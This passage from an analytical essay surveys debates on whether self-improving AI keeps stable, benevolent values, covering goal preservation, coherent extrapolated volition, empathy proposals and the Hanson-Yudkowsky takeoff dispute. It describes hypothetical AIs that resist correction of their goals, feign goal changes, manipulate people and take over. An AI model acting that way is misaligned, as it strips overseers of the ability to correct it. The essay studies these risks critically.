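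The process is also circular, as he acknowledged, because the AI uses its existing values to decide which of them are mistaken. He hoped that an AI with many separate principles and no talent for rationalisation would notice a bad one and remove it. That is plausible when most of its principles are sound. If the error is in the principles it uses to recognise errors, it may approve of the faulty principles and remove the good ones.

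### The Bayesian Boundary

All of these corrections depend on the programmers being able to tell the AI something new. The Bayesian Boundary is the point past which nothing they say gives it new information.

Under Bayes' theorem, a statement counts as evidence only if people are more likely to make it when it is true than when it is false. In the example above, an objection was strong evidence because the programmers hardly ever objected to Friendly actions. If they had objected in all 100,000 cases, the chance that this action was unFriendly would have stayed at 10 per cent. An objection would also change nothing if the AI understood the programmers well enough to be certain beforehand that they would object, because it would already have taken their opinion into account.

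*Creating Friendly AI* describes a related limit on how far an AI would trust its programmers. After reading about human nature, the AI might conclude that there is at least a 0.2 per cent chance that they are badly biased and overstate their confidence in everything, including their own reliability. It would then never be more than 99.8 per cent sure of anything on their word alone. Insisting that they were reliable would not remove the doubt, since biased programmers would insist on it too. Exaggerating their certainty would not help either, because if statements they called 99 per cent certain turned out to be right only 80 per cent of the time, the AI would learn to read "99 per cent" as 80.

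For this reason Yudkowsky told programmers never to lie to the AI, even to make it safer. An AI that caught them in a lie would have to consider that they might also have lied about how to detect lies, and the doubt could spread to nearly everything they had taught it.

After crossing the boundary, the AI may still care what people want, and it might do exactly as they wish because it already knows their wishes better than they can express them. But if it has misunderstood something important, people can no longer correct it by talking to it. The AI has to find the mistake itself, so its ability to correct its own values needs to be sound before it outgrows its teachers. One proposed remedy, controlled ascent, is for the AI to slow its own growth while they still have something to teach it.

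### Gandhi and the pill

Yudkowsky and colleagues give a much simpler argument for stable values, using Gandhi as an example. Gandhi does not want to kill people. If someone offers him a pill that he knows would make him want to kill, he will refuse it, because he can foresee the murders and, by his present values, thinks them wrong.

For an AI, the reasoning goes like this:

1. The AI chooses between actions by predicting their results and judging these by its present goals.
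2. Changing its goals is one of the actions open to it.
3. If it changed them, its future self would work towards something else.
4. So it would usually achieve less of what it now wants, and it has a reason not to make the change.

Stephen Omohundro, an American computer scientist, argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that AI systems with very different goals would tend to protect those goals from change, just as they would tend to acquire resources, because both help achieve almost any goal.

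The argument is a response to the common fear that an AI able to rewrite its goals would discard them as soon as it could. The argument has exceptions. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky imagined someone threatening to destroy an AI unless it changed its goals. Changing them could be the best choice even by the AI's existing goals, although pretending to change them would be better still.

A more serious problem is that the argument applies to bad goals as well as good ones. An AI that wants to fill the world with paperclips would refuse a pill that made it care about people. Even well-meant goals can contain mistakes, and the reasoning that leads Gandhi to refuse the pill would also lead the AI to stop its programmers from correcting them. The AI with three supergoals refused to give one up for the same reason. In 2001 Yudkowsky had listed "preserving the current supergoal content" among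 the tendencies that designers should prevent.

The problem also appears in the 2010 paper, which gives the example of an AI with the explicit moral values of 1800 that might now be fighting to bring back slavery. Most random changes to its values would be even worse, so letting them change at random cannot be the solution.

Gandhi's choice is also easy because he knows what the pill does. Yudkowsky and colleagues likewise say that goals should be stable if the AI can correctly predict the results of modifying itself. A real upgrade might improve the AI's memory but also very slightly change how much it cares about people, without anyone noticing. Small risks add up over many upgrades. Suppose each upgrade has a one-in-a-million chance of altering the AI's values, independently of the others, and nothing ever corrects the damage. After a million upgrades, the chance that its values are intact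 is about 37 per cent. After a billion, it is practically zero. For the values to have a 99 per cent chance of surviving a billion upgrades, the risk from each would have to be about one in 100 billion.

The argument also assumes that the AI can identify its goals. Gandhi knows that he opposes killing, but a system whose aims exist only as patterns among billions of learned numbers might have no clear statement of them to compare with its successor's. Even if it wanted to keep its values, it might not know which parts of itself to leave unchanged.

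### Values that drift and then freeze

*What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky's 2008 summary of his positions, describes what happens if the AI meets the condition about prediction only late in its development. Researchers who only shallowly understand their own work build an AI that can improve itself haphazardly. Each change makes it more capable overall, but some also shift its values. Eventually it becomes intelligent enough to guarantee that further changes will preserve its values, and then "its values freeze (forever)".

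Here the Gandhi argument applies only after the AI's values have changed. At first the AI cannot tell which changes to itself would alter its values, so it makes some that do. Once it can tell, it protects whatever values it has by then. The more competent it becomes, the less chance anyone has of undoing the damage. Yudkowsky regarded this as the default outcome of a hard takeoff.

He hoped for an AI that would change itself only if it had a guarantee that its values would stay the same, even over a billion changes in a row. The guarantee would cover what the AI is trying to do, not what happens in the world as a result. Yudkowsky and colleagues explain the difference with Deep Blue, the computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Nobody could have proved by inspecting the program that it would win, but they could have checked that it was searching for winning positions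 and not for losing ones. Because computer chips are almost perfectly predictable, the group hoped for equally strong assurances about how an AI would rewrite itself. Whether a mind can prove such things about a successor cleverer than itself is a separate and difficult question.

By this time Yudkowsky had abandoned much of his 2001 optimism, though his later texts seldom criticise the earlier design by name. *Creating Friendly AI* claims that if an AI wants to be Friendly and its goals are coherent, "each improvement in intelligence makes Friendliness stronger". In the 2008 scenario, greater intelligence makes a mistake permanent. The 2001 design was supposed to tolerate "ludicrous amounts of programmer error", but *What I Think, If Not Why* warns that a single misstep could be fatal. In 2001 he wanted to build confidence through "wisdom tournaments", in which the AI would work out how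 it would behave with false information, biased morals or parts of its mind missing. By 2008 he said that no amount of testing could guarantee that programmers had passed on the right values.

Yudkowsky's thinking had begun to change by 2004. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) lists several relatively easy ways to wipe out humanity, including building a self-modifying system that works by probabilities and does not keep a fixed target as it changes. His example was directed evolution, in which designers breed programs by selecting the best. The warning does not fully apply to the 2001 design, which was probabilistic but did have a target, the "real" Friendliness that its goals were meant to describe. Still, that design left everything open to revision, including the rules for revising, and he now wanted something in the AI that would demonstrably stay the same.

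### Coherent extrapolated volition

If one part of the AI will never change, it is crucial to choose the right part. Yudkowsky proposed fixing a method for working out what humanity would want, and letting that method supply the AI's values. Such an AI, built in 1800, would not have made slavery permanent, provided that people at the time would have rejected slavery if they had known more and thought about it for longer.

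Yudkowsky explains his idea of volition with a man called Fred, who has to choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Fred guesses wrongly and asks for box A. Someone who knows that the diamond is in box B would not be helping Fred by handing him box A. Fred decided on box A, but his volition was for the box with the diamond.

"Extrapolated" means that the AI works out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had developed further together. For example, a man who hates his neighbour and decides to kill him might also believe that hatred never justifies killing. If he would be horrified by the murder once his hatred had faded, his extrapolated volition does not include it.

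"Coherent" means that the AI acts where these wishes agree. This is different from a majority vote, because strong and settled wishes count for more than weak or confused ones. A firm preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a vague one held by 60 per cent. Yudkowsky proposed three rough measures of how far to trust an extrapolation:

- **Spread** is how unpredictable the result is. Someone might or might not want a banana tomorrow, depending on events that nobody can foresee.
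- **Muddle** is how far the person's wishes contradict each other, as when someone would complain about getting the banana and also about not getting it.
- **Distance** is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as he or she is now.

The AI would need far more agreement to make something happen than to prevent it. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we could not understand. That would be a poor reason to fill everyone's life with cheesecake, though it might be a good reason to stop people from destroying existing cheesecakes. If human wishes proved too chaotic to extrapolate, a young AI should call a programmer or shut itself down rather than guess.

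The method could replace itself. *What I Think, If Not Why* describes it as finding the conclusions that humanity might reach on reflection and then overwriting the current AI with new code. Yudkowsky pictured a good result as a superintelligence that set up better rules for the world, faded into the background and vanished when people no longer needed it. But he thought it would be wrong to program that picture into the AI, because it was only his.

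Giving an AI the goal of carrying out humanity's extrapolated volition fixes the weakness in the Gandhi argument if the method is right. The AI would guard that goal as stubbornly as Gandhi guards his, while its practical values could still improve. But an error in the method would be as permanent as any other error, because someone has to decide beforehand whose wishes count and what "the people we wished we were" means, and the AI would then protect those decisions.

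### Who gave the programmers the right?

Hanson made a moral objection in the comments on *What I Think, If Not Why*. He said that loving whichever woman a panel of judges would choose is still a love, just as loving a particular woman is. In the same way, an AI that follows humanity's extrapolated wishes follows a value its makers picked. Many people would see the attempt to put it in charge of the world as an act of war against them, however superior it may be.

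Yudkowsky replied that someone who divides a pie into fair shares is not on the same moral level as someone who grabs the whole pie, even though both are doing what they prefer. He is right that the content of the choice matters. But the fairness of the shares does not settle who should do the dividing, and his programmers would start the AI before anyone else had agreed to the procedure. In the 2004 paper, he gives human beings a more cautious rule. If Fred has heard an argument and still disagrees, he says, Fred's friends should leave it there, because people are bad at extrapolating one another's wishes and too fond of interfering. He exempts a superintelligence because he expects it to extrapolate far better, but the people subject to it would have to take that on trust.

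Cortese (2014), in *The Maximally Distributed Intelligence Explosion*, would object to the plan even if it worked perfectly. He considers it wrong to create any agent that decides humanity's fate, because people have a deep need to determine their own lives. He also thinks the plan would wrong the AI, because an intelligent being that can modify itself should be free to form its own ethics rather than be bound to the values of a species it was built to surpass.

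The objection on humanity's behalf has some force against any single superintelligence, although an AI that stepped aside once people could manage without it would partly answer it. The objection on the AI's behalf is weaker. A mind needs some values before it can judge any others, so its makers cannot avoid influencing it, whether well or badly. If the AI has interests of its own, its makers have a reason to choose its values carefully, not to leave them to chance.

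Cortese instead proposes keeping humans and AI roughly equal. The AI would treat raising human intelligence to the level it was about to reach as a necessary step before each round of self-improvement. He presents the plan as a way to avoid the problem of keeping an AI's goals stable. But the AI could improve itself much faster by skipping this step, so it would keep raising human intelligence only if it still wanted humans to be its equals after every rewrite of itself.

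## The claim that an empathetic AI would be benevolent

Most people who refrain from harming others do so because they feel for them, would feel guilty, or were brought up well, without ever having worked out a definition of the good. Several writers thought that similar motives would make a better foundation for a safe AI than Yudkowsky's carefully designed goals. They disagreed about whether an AI would come to care about people just by understanding them, or whether its makers would have to design it to care.

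### Pearce's argument from understanding

Pearce (2012), in *The Biointelligence Explosion*, argues that a mind that fully understood other minds could not be indifferent to them. His reasoning runs roughly like this:

1. A mind is intelligent to the extent that it represents the world adequately.
2. The world includes first-person facts, such as what a particular pain is like for the creature that has it. These are as objective as the mass of an electron.
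3. Agony matters by its very nature, so anyone who thinks yours doesn't matter has failed to represent it properly.
4. A mind that represented everyone's experience without bias would therefore try to relieve suffering wherever it could, just as people pull a hand out of a fire without first consulting a theory of ethics.

He calls such a mind a full-spectrum superintelligence, provided that it also has the mathematical and logical ability that IQ tests measure. His model for it is mirror-touch synaesthesia, a rare condition in which people feel pain when they see someone else get hurt. He accepts that wanting happiness for oneself is different from wanting it for everyone, and gives Genghis Khan as an example. In his account, impartially taking others' perspectives would lead a mind from the first to the second.

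Pearce doubts that any digital computer could be such a mind. The brain processes colour, shape and movement in different places but combines them into a single experience, and nobody knows how. Pearce conjectures that the brain does this through quantum coherence, a state in which many particles behave as one system, and that ordinary computers have no unified experience because they lack it. He admits that few researchers agree. The physicist Max Tegmark estimated that coherence in a warm brain would break down within about 10^-13 seconds, so Pearce has to suppose that the brain runs through coherent states extremely quickly.

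Pearce therefore expects the self-improvers to be people who edit their own genes, with conventional AI as a tool. He gives an example of how complicated this would be. Mice with extra copies of a gene for a certain brain receptor learn better but also seem more sensitive to pain. A person who copied the change might want a second edit to dull the pain, and that edit could have side effects of its own. Pearce thinks changes to inherited genes would take centuries or longer to add up. Editing the bodies of living people would be faster, but he says proper trials would take decades, so this kind of explosion would be far slower than a hard takeoff.

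The result would also not be Friendly in Yudkowsky's sense, which rules out involuntary alteration, however blissful. Pearce finds it unclear why a benevolent superintelligence would want human beings to continue in their present form, and he allows that it might turn a person's matter into a "blissful smart angel". In the slides for his talk *What Is Empathetic Superintelligence?*, he raises the possibility that a "hug" from a benevolent superintelligence would convert people into utilitronium, a hypothetical material that contains as much pleasure as possible. The next line is "What happens if empathetic Superintelligence goes FOOM?", and the slides do not answer it.

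### Knowing a feeling and caring about it

Sociopaths are an obvious problem for Pearce because they don't care about their victims' suffering, even though they know about it. He replies that they know their victims suffer but not what the suffering is like. This reply saves the argument by making it partly a matter of definition, since any mind that doesn't care, however capable, counts as lacking full understanding.

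The blog Qualia Computing reposted the argument as *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?*, and a reader, G Gordon Worley III, objected that Pearce assumes a superintelligence would model other minds as humans do, by reusing the machinery with which it models itself. A defender of Pearce answered that an AI with no experiences could take over the world but would never understand experience. This concedes that an unfeeling AI could win a takeoff, and people would be no safer because it wasn't a full-spectrum superintelligence.

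Pearce expected an unfeeling AI to have a serious handicap: it would be bad at reading minds, so cunning humans could outwit it. Language models have made this much less plausible, because they run on digital hardware and can discuss people's motives and feelings in detail. Either they have experiences, or an AI can do a great deal of mind-reading without having any.

In *Sympathetic Minds* (2009), Yudkowsky explains why humans combine empathy with sympathy and why an AI need not. He uses "empathy" to mean predicting another mind by making one's own brain behave like it, and "sympathy" to mean sharing the other's feelings, so that one winces when the other winces. Brains are too complicated to understand from scratch, so our ancestors used their own brains to predict other people. Once they could do this, sympathy was a short evolutionary step, and it was useful because it led people to help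 their relatives and allies in many situations.

An AI could instead model a person separately from its own state of mind, perhaps using quite different algorithms. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that wants only paperclips but needs human help to make them. It would work out how to make people like it, and might learn to smile at them, but would see them as machines with buttons to press.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the name "orthogonality thesis" for the general principle that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. The thesis is about what is possible, not what is likely, so it gives no reason to expect an empathetic AI to turn out badly. But it does mean we can't conclude that an AI wishes us well just because it understands us perfectly.

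Sympathy might still arise by accident. *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* describes how this could happen in an AI that learns to predict which situations will be good or bad for it. If its internal representation of "I am hurt" closely resembles its representation of "you are hurt", some of the negative value it has learned for the first will spill over to the second. In *Against empathy-by-default*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes replies that the AI could learn to value the two situations separately. Adults similarly learn that tofu and feta are different foods, and don't come to like feta because they like tofu, although the two have something in common.

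The same learning process should gradually remove accidental sympathy. Suppose the AI values its own injury at −10 and, through spillover, expects −4 when it sees someone else injured, but then nothing bad happens to it. If each such experience halves the error, its estimate goes from −4 to −2, then −1, then −0.5. Shared representations may well be common, and *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment* (2025) reports them in small networks that play a cooperation game, but concern for others will last only if something keeps rewarding it.

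### Hibbard's loving machines

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, wanted to supply that reward deliberately. In a 2001 article, which Yudkowsky later quoted at length, he proposed machines whose "primary, innate emotion is unconditional love for all humans". Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire what these machines had learned into more intelligent ones, whose reward would be positive when people were happy and negative when they were not. The intelligent machines would also learn to predict people's happiness, so that they could plan for it.

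In May 2003, Yudkowsky objected on a mailing list that a drug or quintillions of tiny mannequins with happy faces could satisfy this goal. He said the design would appear to work until the AI was powerful enough to replace people. Hibbard answered that a baby first loves its mother for simple things such as warmth, milk and smiles, and that this love grows much richer as the baby's mind develops. He said that he cared about the sound of happiness in his wife's voice, but that it had never occurred to him to replace her with a doll and a tape recording.

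The argument resumed in 2006, when Yudkowsky drafted a chapter suggesting that Hibbard's AI might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) called this self-contradictory, because the AI would have to be clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to distinguish a smiley face from a human one.

Yudkowsky replied that being able to tell two things apart is different from classifying them as people would. Suppose the young AI's teachers show it three human smiles marked as good, and some dogs, cats, boats and cars marked as bad. "Count only real human smiles" fits all the examples, and so does "count anything shaped like a smile". If the AI learns the second rule, it will count a smiley as good, even though it can easily see that a smiley is not a human face. More intelligence doesn't help, because the examples don't show which rule the teachers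 had in mind. Yudkowsky compared this to a story, possibly apocryphal, about a neural network that the US Army wanted to use for spotting camouflaged tanks. The photographs with tanks happened to have been taken on cloudy days, so the network learned to recognise cloudy days.

By then Hibbard had revised his design. In his 2004 version, the AI would keep learning what made humans happy, and its reward for getting this right would be people's agreement. Yudkowsky thought this version had the same problem, because the AI would make tiny loudspeakers that chirped "Yes! Good job!"

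Six years later, in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) admitted a different mistake, which was that his AI would modify people to make them easier to satisfy. He still thought the smiley argument was wrong, but now considered it moot. His own objection is more damaging because it applies even if the AI recognises happiness perfectly. The AI would make real people genuinely satisfied, but by changing them in a way they would have refused.

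Hibbard also argued, in the *Muehlhauser Hibbard Dialogue on AGI*, that any machine intelligent enough to threaten humanity could learn human values. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran Yudkowsky's institute, agreed but pointed out that it might not be motivated to act on them.

### Upbringing and reasoning

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who had praised *Creating Friendly AI* when it came out, put more trust in upbringing. In a 2012 paper, he and Joel Pitt recommended teaching ethics to an AI through constant interaction with people, in stages suited to its development, and keeping the early rounds of self-improvement slow enough for people to stay closely involved. He thought a mind learns values through practice, more like a language than a list of rules.

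Upbringing works on children partly because they already want comfort and approval. A loving home will make a puppy affectionate, but not a python. Goertzel saw that the AI would need a suitable nature and wanted to engineer humanlike ethical capacities into it. His plan also needs enough time to teach the AI. If it goes from a childlike level to superintelligence in an afternoon, most of the lessons will never take place.

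Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, hopes that an AI might reason its way to ethics without any special feelings. His argument has six steps:

1. Nobody can fully specify a complex goal in advance. Even "make as many paperclips as possible" leaves open whether staples count, or paperclips 20 nanometres long, or paperclips in a world with no paper left to clip.
2. The AI therefore has to learn what its final goal is.
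3. It cannot judge possible final goals by some deeper goal, because the deeper one would then be the real final goal. It has to look for the interpretation that fits best with everything else it believes and wants.
4. Its plans also have to fit together over time, so it must treat its future self as a partner. Petersen illustrates this with Hortense, who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. She books surgery without enough anaesthetic for a Tuesday, knows that she will want to cancel when the day arrives, and so has to hire thugs to drag her there.
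5. Software can be copied, split and merged, so there is no sharp line between an AI's future self and its descendants, or between its past self and the people who designed it. Their purposes help it work out its own.
6. Those people's goals are bound up with other people's in turn. An AI that tries to reconcile everybody's goals is already reasoning ethically.

Petersen gives this argument about a 30 per cent chance of being right, which is generous for an argument with six steps. If the steps were independent, each would need to be about 82 per cent likely for all six to have a 30 per cent chance of holding.

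The fifth step looks the weakest. A woman may understand why her parents wanted her to become a dentist, and see that their hopes shaped her, without concluding that she wants to be one. Yudkowsky's 2001 design had the AI treat its programmers' intentions as evidence about its goal, whereas Petersen's argument requires the AI to do so without being instructed to. Petersen also admits that his argument doesn't apply to an AI with a simple goal. If the goal were to make paperclips of an exactly specified alloy, shape and size, the AI would have nothing to interpret, and people "would still be in serious trouble".

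### Why not copy human friendship?

If neither understanding nor reasoning reliably leads to benevolence, designers might copy the instincts that make people kind. Yudkowsky considered and rejected this approach in 2001.

He divided human friendship into two parts. One is the exchange of favours between rough equals, which any intelligent agent will discover for itself, even if its ultimate goal is a 200-foot cheesecake or the extermination of humanity. It would not protect people once the AI no longer needed them. The other is loyalty that lasts after it stops being useful. People evolved this loyalty because they had to choose allies in an unpredictable world, and because others prefer friends who will stand by them. An AI would have it only if someone built it in.

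Yudkowsky saw no reason why "be loyal to people who were kind to you" should be easier to build than "be Friendly to people". He thought loyalty was riskier, because an AI that felt indebted to its makers might settle the debt by giving them 1 per cent of the galaxy and keep the rest.

Yudkowsky also worried about what else an AI would inherit along with the instincts. People tend to overestimate their own fitness to rule, and he explained this with the example of four hunter-gatherers who want to be chief. The one who sincerely but wrongly believes he would govern far better than the others can make the best promises without lying, so evolution favours this kind of mistake. An AI copied from human nature might inherit this tendency to self-deception along with the friendliness. Copying only some of the instincts could be worse, because human drives restrain one another. He warned that an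 AI with self-interest as its only supergoal would be selfish in the way a bacterium is.

Human sympathy is also partial. In *Sympathetic Minds*, Yudkowsky guesses that it is on by default, but people can switch it off for enemies. Pearce agrees that this is dangerous. He notes that oxytocin, a hormone that promotes trust, can strengthen bonds within a group while making people less friendly to outsiders. In his slides, he adds that a selective understanding of others makes people better interrogators and torturers. He wants to replace human empathy with something much more impartial.

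An AI with human-style sympathy would need a way to decide who belonged to its group. If it felt most for the minds most like its own, it would favor its own copies. Impartial sympathy would avoid that problem but bring back the risk that the AI would remake people for the sake of everyone's happiness.

### Emotions that the AI cannot edit

In *Implementing a Safe "Seed" Self*, Waser (2014) proposes giving an AI moral emotions that it cannot change, just as people cannot change their capacity for guilt and shame. He starts from the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt's definition of morality as whatever suppresses or regulates selfishness and makes cooperative social life possible. He argues that reason alone does not keep people moral, because they are very good at finding reasons for what they already want to do, so he wants the AI's emotions to be able to overrule its calculations. The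 AI would judge an action by estimating how much it helps or hinders other individuals in pursuing aims that almost everyone shares, such as survival, self-improvement and belonging to a community.

Waser believes that selfish AIs would eventually lose out, because a diverse group achieves more than one enormous mind and because those they threaten would eventually turn on them. He notes the objection that an AI might be too powerful for anyone to threaten, and he concedes that a badly designed one could behave like a sociopath for long enough to do serious harm. He therefore wants the emotions fixed from the start. They would apply equally to humans and machines, since he regards it as immoral to put humanity first regardless of the cost to others.

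A seed AI that is distressed by others' suffering, and is mainly trying to avoid feeling bad, could end its distress by solving everyone's problems. But if it can edit its emotions, it could more easily stop itself from feeling that suffering, which might take one line of code. People do something similar when they change the channel during a charity appeal.

If the AI's goal is to reduce S itself, editing e achieves nothing and may deprive it of useful information. It would refuse the edit for the same reason Gandhi refuses the pill. Empathy is therefore stable under self-editing if the AI values other people's welfare for its own sake, but then the goal protects the empathy, not the other way round.

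Waser's answer is to lock the emotions against change. He cites Eurisko, in which Lenat had to protect part of the code. One of its rules was that all machine-made rules were terrible and should be eliminated. By luck, one of the first rules it eliminated was itself. Waser also doubts that Yudkowsky's single supergoal would survive accidents, sabotage or hidden contradictions without such protection.

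A partial lock is coherent, because an AI that redesigns its memory, planning and hardware but leaves one module unchanged is still improving itself recursively. But the module depends on information from the rest of the mind. If it responds to a pattern that means "a person is in pain", and the AI reorganises its concepts so that the pattern means something else, the module will respond to the wrong things. Somebody then has to update it, and as the AI grows more complicated, the AI may be the only one that knows how.

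The AI could also leave its own module alone and build a successor without one. To prevent this, the lock would have to make the AI want every successor to have the same emotions, and want those emotions to work as intended. But the lock was supposed to replace this kind of goal preservation. As Yudkowsky thought, locking suits only a young AI, whose module people can still repair themselves.

### Byrnes on brain-like AI

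Byrnes holds the older view that AI will go FOOM, and he also has an unusually detailed interest in human kindness. In two June 2025 posts titled "Foom & Doom", he argued that large language models probably won't lead to superintelligence. He expects researchers to discover a different kind of AI that learns more like the human brain does. It might look unimpressive until quite late, then need very little further research and only modest hardware to go far beyond human ability. A small group could therefore produce a sudden, local takeoff.

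Byrnes expects such an AI to be ruthless by default. In his account of the brain, a powerful learning system acquires knowledge and skills, while a separate, largely inborn system supplies the rewards that shape what a person wants. Human rewards include social instincts, such as pleasure in a friend's happiness and a wish for the approval of people we admire. An AI with a similar learning system but a simple reward would become just as competent without becoming kind. Byrnes therefore tries to work out how the brain produces its social instincts, so that designers could give an AI something comparable.

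Byrnes's approach is a more promising use of human nature than waiting for empathy to appear, because he is looking for the mechanism that keeps concern for others from fading. His research is unfinished, and he does not claim to have a design that would work. His forecast of takeoff is equally uncertain, because it concerns a kind of AI that did not exist when he wrote. Even a faithful copy of human social instincts would favor some people over others, and evolution never tested those instincts in a mind that could rewrite them.

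### What empathy does to the capacity for takeoff

In Byrnes's account, the social instincts affect what the AI wants, and the learning system determines how capable it can become. Adding the instincts would therefore have little effect on its capacity for takeoff. Most of the other proposals imply the same. An AI needs good algorithms, hardware and data to improve itself, and none of these depends on whether it cares about people.

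Empathy could slightly speed up or slow down an AI's takeoff. An AI that understands people well can win their help, raise money and avoid alarming them, which would speed its growth. But it only needs to predict people to do this, so the paperclip maker in *Sympathetic Minds* would have the same advantage. An AI that wanted to keep its emotions intact would have to check them after every major change. If each round of improvement took nine days and the check took one more, fifty rounds would take 500 days instead of 450. The checks would delay the takeoff but not prevent it, unless they became much harder as the AI grew more complex.

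Pearce's theory is the main exception. If full superintelligence requires a mind with unified experience, and digital computers cannot have such experience, then an empathetic seed AI cannot run on ordinary chips, and people who edit their own brains will improve only as fast as biology allows. But this would not stop an unfeeling AI from becoming powerful enough to decide what happens to those people.

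Waser proposes another way to limit takeoff, which is to make an AI that would not want to outgrow everyone else even if it could. One of his unbreakable emotional rules is that "no self will want to be without peer", because he thinks that any individual of unmatched power, size or speed creates far more problems than benefits for its community.

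## The case against a single runaway machine

Waser wanted AIs that would refuse to outgrow their peers. Hanson thought an AI would rarely be able to do so, because even very fast growth would spread across a whole economy. Other critics doubt that self-improvement will produce such growth, arguing that each improvement will be harder to find than the last or that the rest of the world will slow progress.

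Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century, with almost unprecedented effects, and both wanted somebody to work on making it friendly. They disagreed about the chance of a sudden local takeoff by a single hand-coded program. Hanson put it below 1 per cent and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10 per cent.

### Growth that spreads

Hanson reasons more from economic history than from the design of minds. His 2008 article *Economics of the Singularity* estimates that the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years among foragers, every 900 years among farmers and every 15 years in the industrial era. If another jump comes, he expects it to take several years and to make growth 100 to 1,000 times faster. The economy would then double every eight weeks at the slower rate, or every five or six days at the faster one. This pattern rests on only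 a handful of jumps, and Hanson put the chance that it would not continue at between a quarter and a half.

He also looked at who had gained from each jump. Farming and industry began in particular places, but other people copied them, and no single village or factory took over the world. Hanson attributes this to useful information having leaked more easily by then, partly because people shared more standards. At the origin of life, by contrast, the ancestors of today's organisms seem to have eliminated every trace of any rival form. Yudkowsky expected AI to resemble that case, or the arrival of human brains. The examples differ largely in whether rivals could copy the advance, as Belgium could with British steam engines but chimpanzees could not with human language. Hanson's history therefore supports him only if rival AI projects can copy one another.

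For a closer comparison, Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that makes tools for making better tools. It keeps its improvements secret until its costs are so low that it can dominate most industries. He thought the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart had come nearest to trying this. In 1962 Engelbart proposed a set of computer tools that would help his team build better ones, and in 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. By the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of makers and users.

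Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's team produced too little of the progress it used. It bought its chips and electricity from other people, and its members' brains stayed the same. If a team creates 1 per cent of the progress it depends on, a 50 per cent improvement in its own work speeds it up by only 0.5 per cent. This explains Engelbart's failure without ruling out a takeoff, but it means a project can get far ahead of the rest of the world only if it does most of the relevant work itself, which is a demanding condition.

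Both men came to think that their dispute depended on the question Eurisko had raised, whether good design matters more than accumulated knowledge. Hanson distinguishes a system's architecture, meaning its most important and least modular features, from its content, the many small parts that developers can add or exchange. If AI improves mainly by accumulating content, firms that share content will beat a lone developer who starts from nothing. To win alone, a developer would need a long run of architectural insights. Hanson calculated that twenty in a row, each doubling the system's effectiveness, would multiply it about a million times, and he thought even that was far from enough to take over the world. He also knew of no evidence that so many insights remained to be found.

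The two debated again in person in June 2011, at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. The motion was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the first farmers or industrialists did of theirs. Hanson has not changed his mind since. Tomasik's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* quotes a later post in which Hanson says that in nine years as an AI researcher he never saw the choice between reasonable architectures make a huge difference.

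Tomasik is more impressed by an argument from the writer J. Storrs Hall. An AI that did everything for itself would have to outpace a world economy of seven billion people, with all their factories and natural resources. It would do better to specialise, sell its services and buy whatever else it needed, as most power-hungry people do. But trade might also lead to a takeover. Tomasik points out that an AI could spread very widely by becoming a program that everyone wants to install.

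### Law, insurance and trade

If many AIs share the world, people may not need any one of them to have perfect values. People already live among strangers and companies whose values they don't share. Hanson thought large-scale cooperation works because people dislike risk, fighting destroys the resources at stake, and property rights let people enforce deals that benefit both sides.

Hanson wanted to treat AIs like pit bulls, whose owners should be able to pay if the dogs hurt the neighbours. A developer would have to show, perhaps by buying insurance, that it could cover any plausible damage. Its insurer would have a financial reason to test the AI and slow its development where necessary. Rival projects could also buy shares in one another, so that each would gain something if another won. Hanson compared this to the board game Imperial, whose players are bankers lending money to the great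 powers of the First World War. A player whose country is under threat can either fight or buy control of the country threatening it.

Insurance premiums would give developers too little reason to avoid the outcome Yudkowsky feared, the loss of humanity, because no insurer could pay for it and nobody would be left to make a claim. Hanson saw part of this problem when he wrote that a project might bear less than the full cost of an extremely destructive AI, and that this could justify wider regulation.

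Yudkowsky objected that AIs could keep the peace among themselves and still have no use for people. He argued that trade between humans depends partly on an evolved sense of honour, and that AIs without one would find it easy to agree to exclude the slow, defenceless humans from the system. Hanson replied that the AIs would need property rights to protect them from one another, and would endanger those rights by expropriating people. History is less reassuring than he suggests, since European settlers in North America and Australia took land from the people who lived there while enforcing land titles among themselves. Under Hanson's arrangement, human property is safe only while AIs find it hard to take people's property and still respect one another's, or while people are strong enough to stop them.

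Hanson also worried that if people believed Yudkowsky, they could bring about what Hanson called a total tech war. A project that expects the winner to take everything has reason to share nothing, suppress internal disagreement and rush, and its rivals then have to do the same. Yudkowsky disliked the phrase and thought the technology favoured a single winner however people talked about it. He saw coherent extrapolated volition partly as an attempt to reduce the conflict, because projects that all meant to carry out humanity's considered wishes would have less to fight over than if one were committed to libertarianism and another to social democracy.

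### How a project might keep its lead

Copying by rivals holds back a leader only if it happens in time. Yudkowsky imagined several countries racing to create uploads, which are scanned human brains running as software. (Hanson called them ems and thought they would probably arrive before hand-coded AI.) In this race, one team succeeds a day before the others, and its uploads think 10,000 times as fast as a person. Every hour they do more than a year's work, some of it on making themselves even faster.

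The team could publish its methods and let everyone catch up. But it would have to trust that no partner was hiding a trick that made uploads ten times faster, since using it for even one day might decide the race. Yudkowsky used this scenario, which he didn't expect to happen, to show that races become less stable as competitors get better at speeding up their own research.

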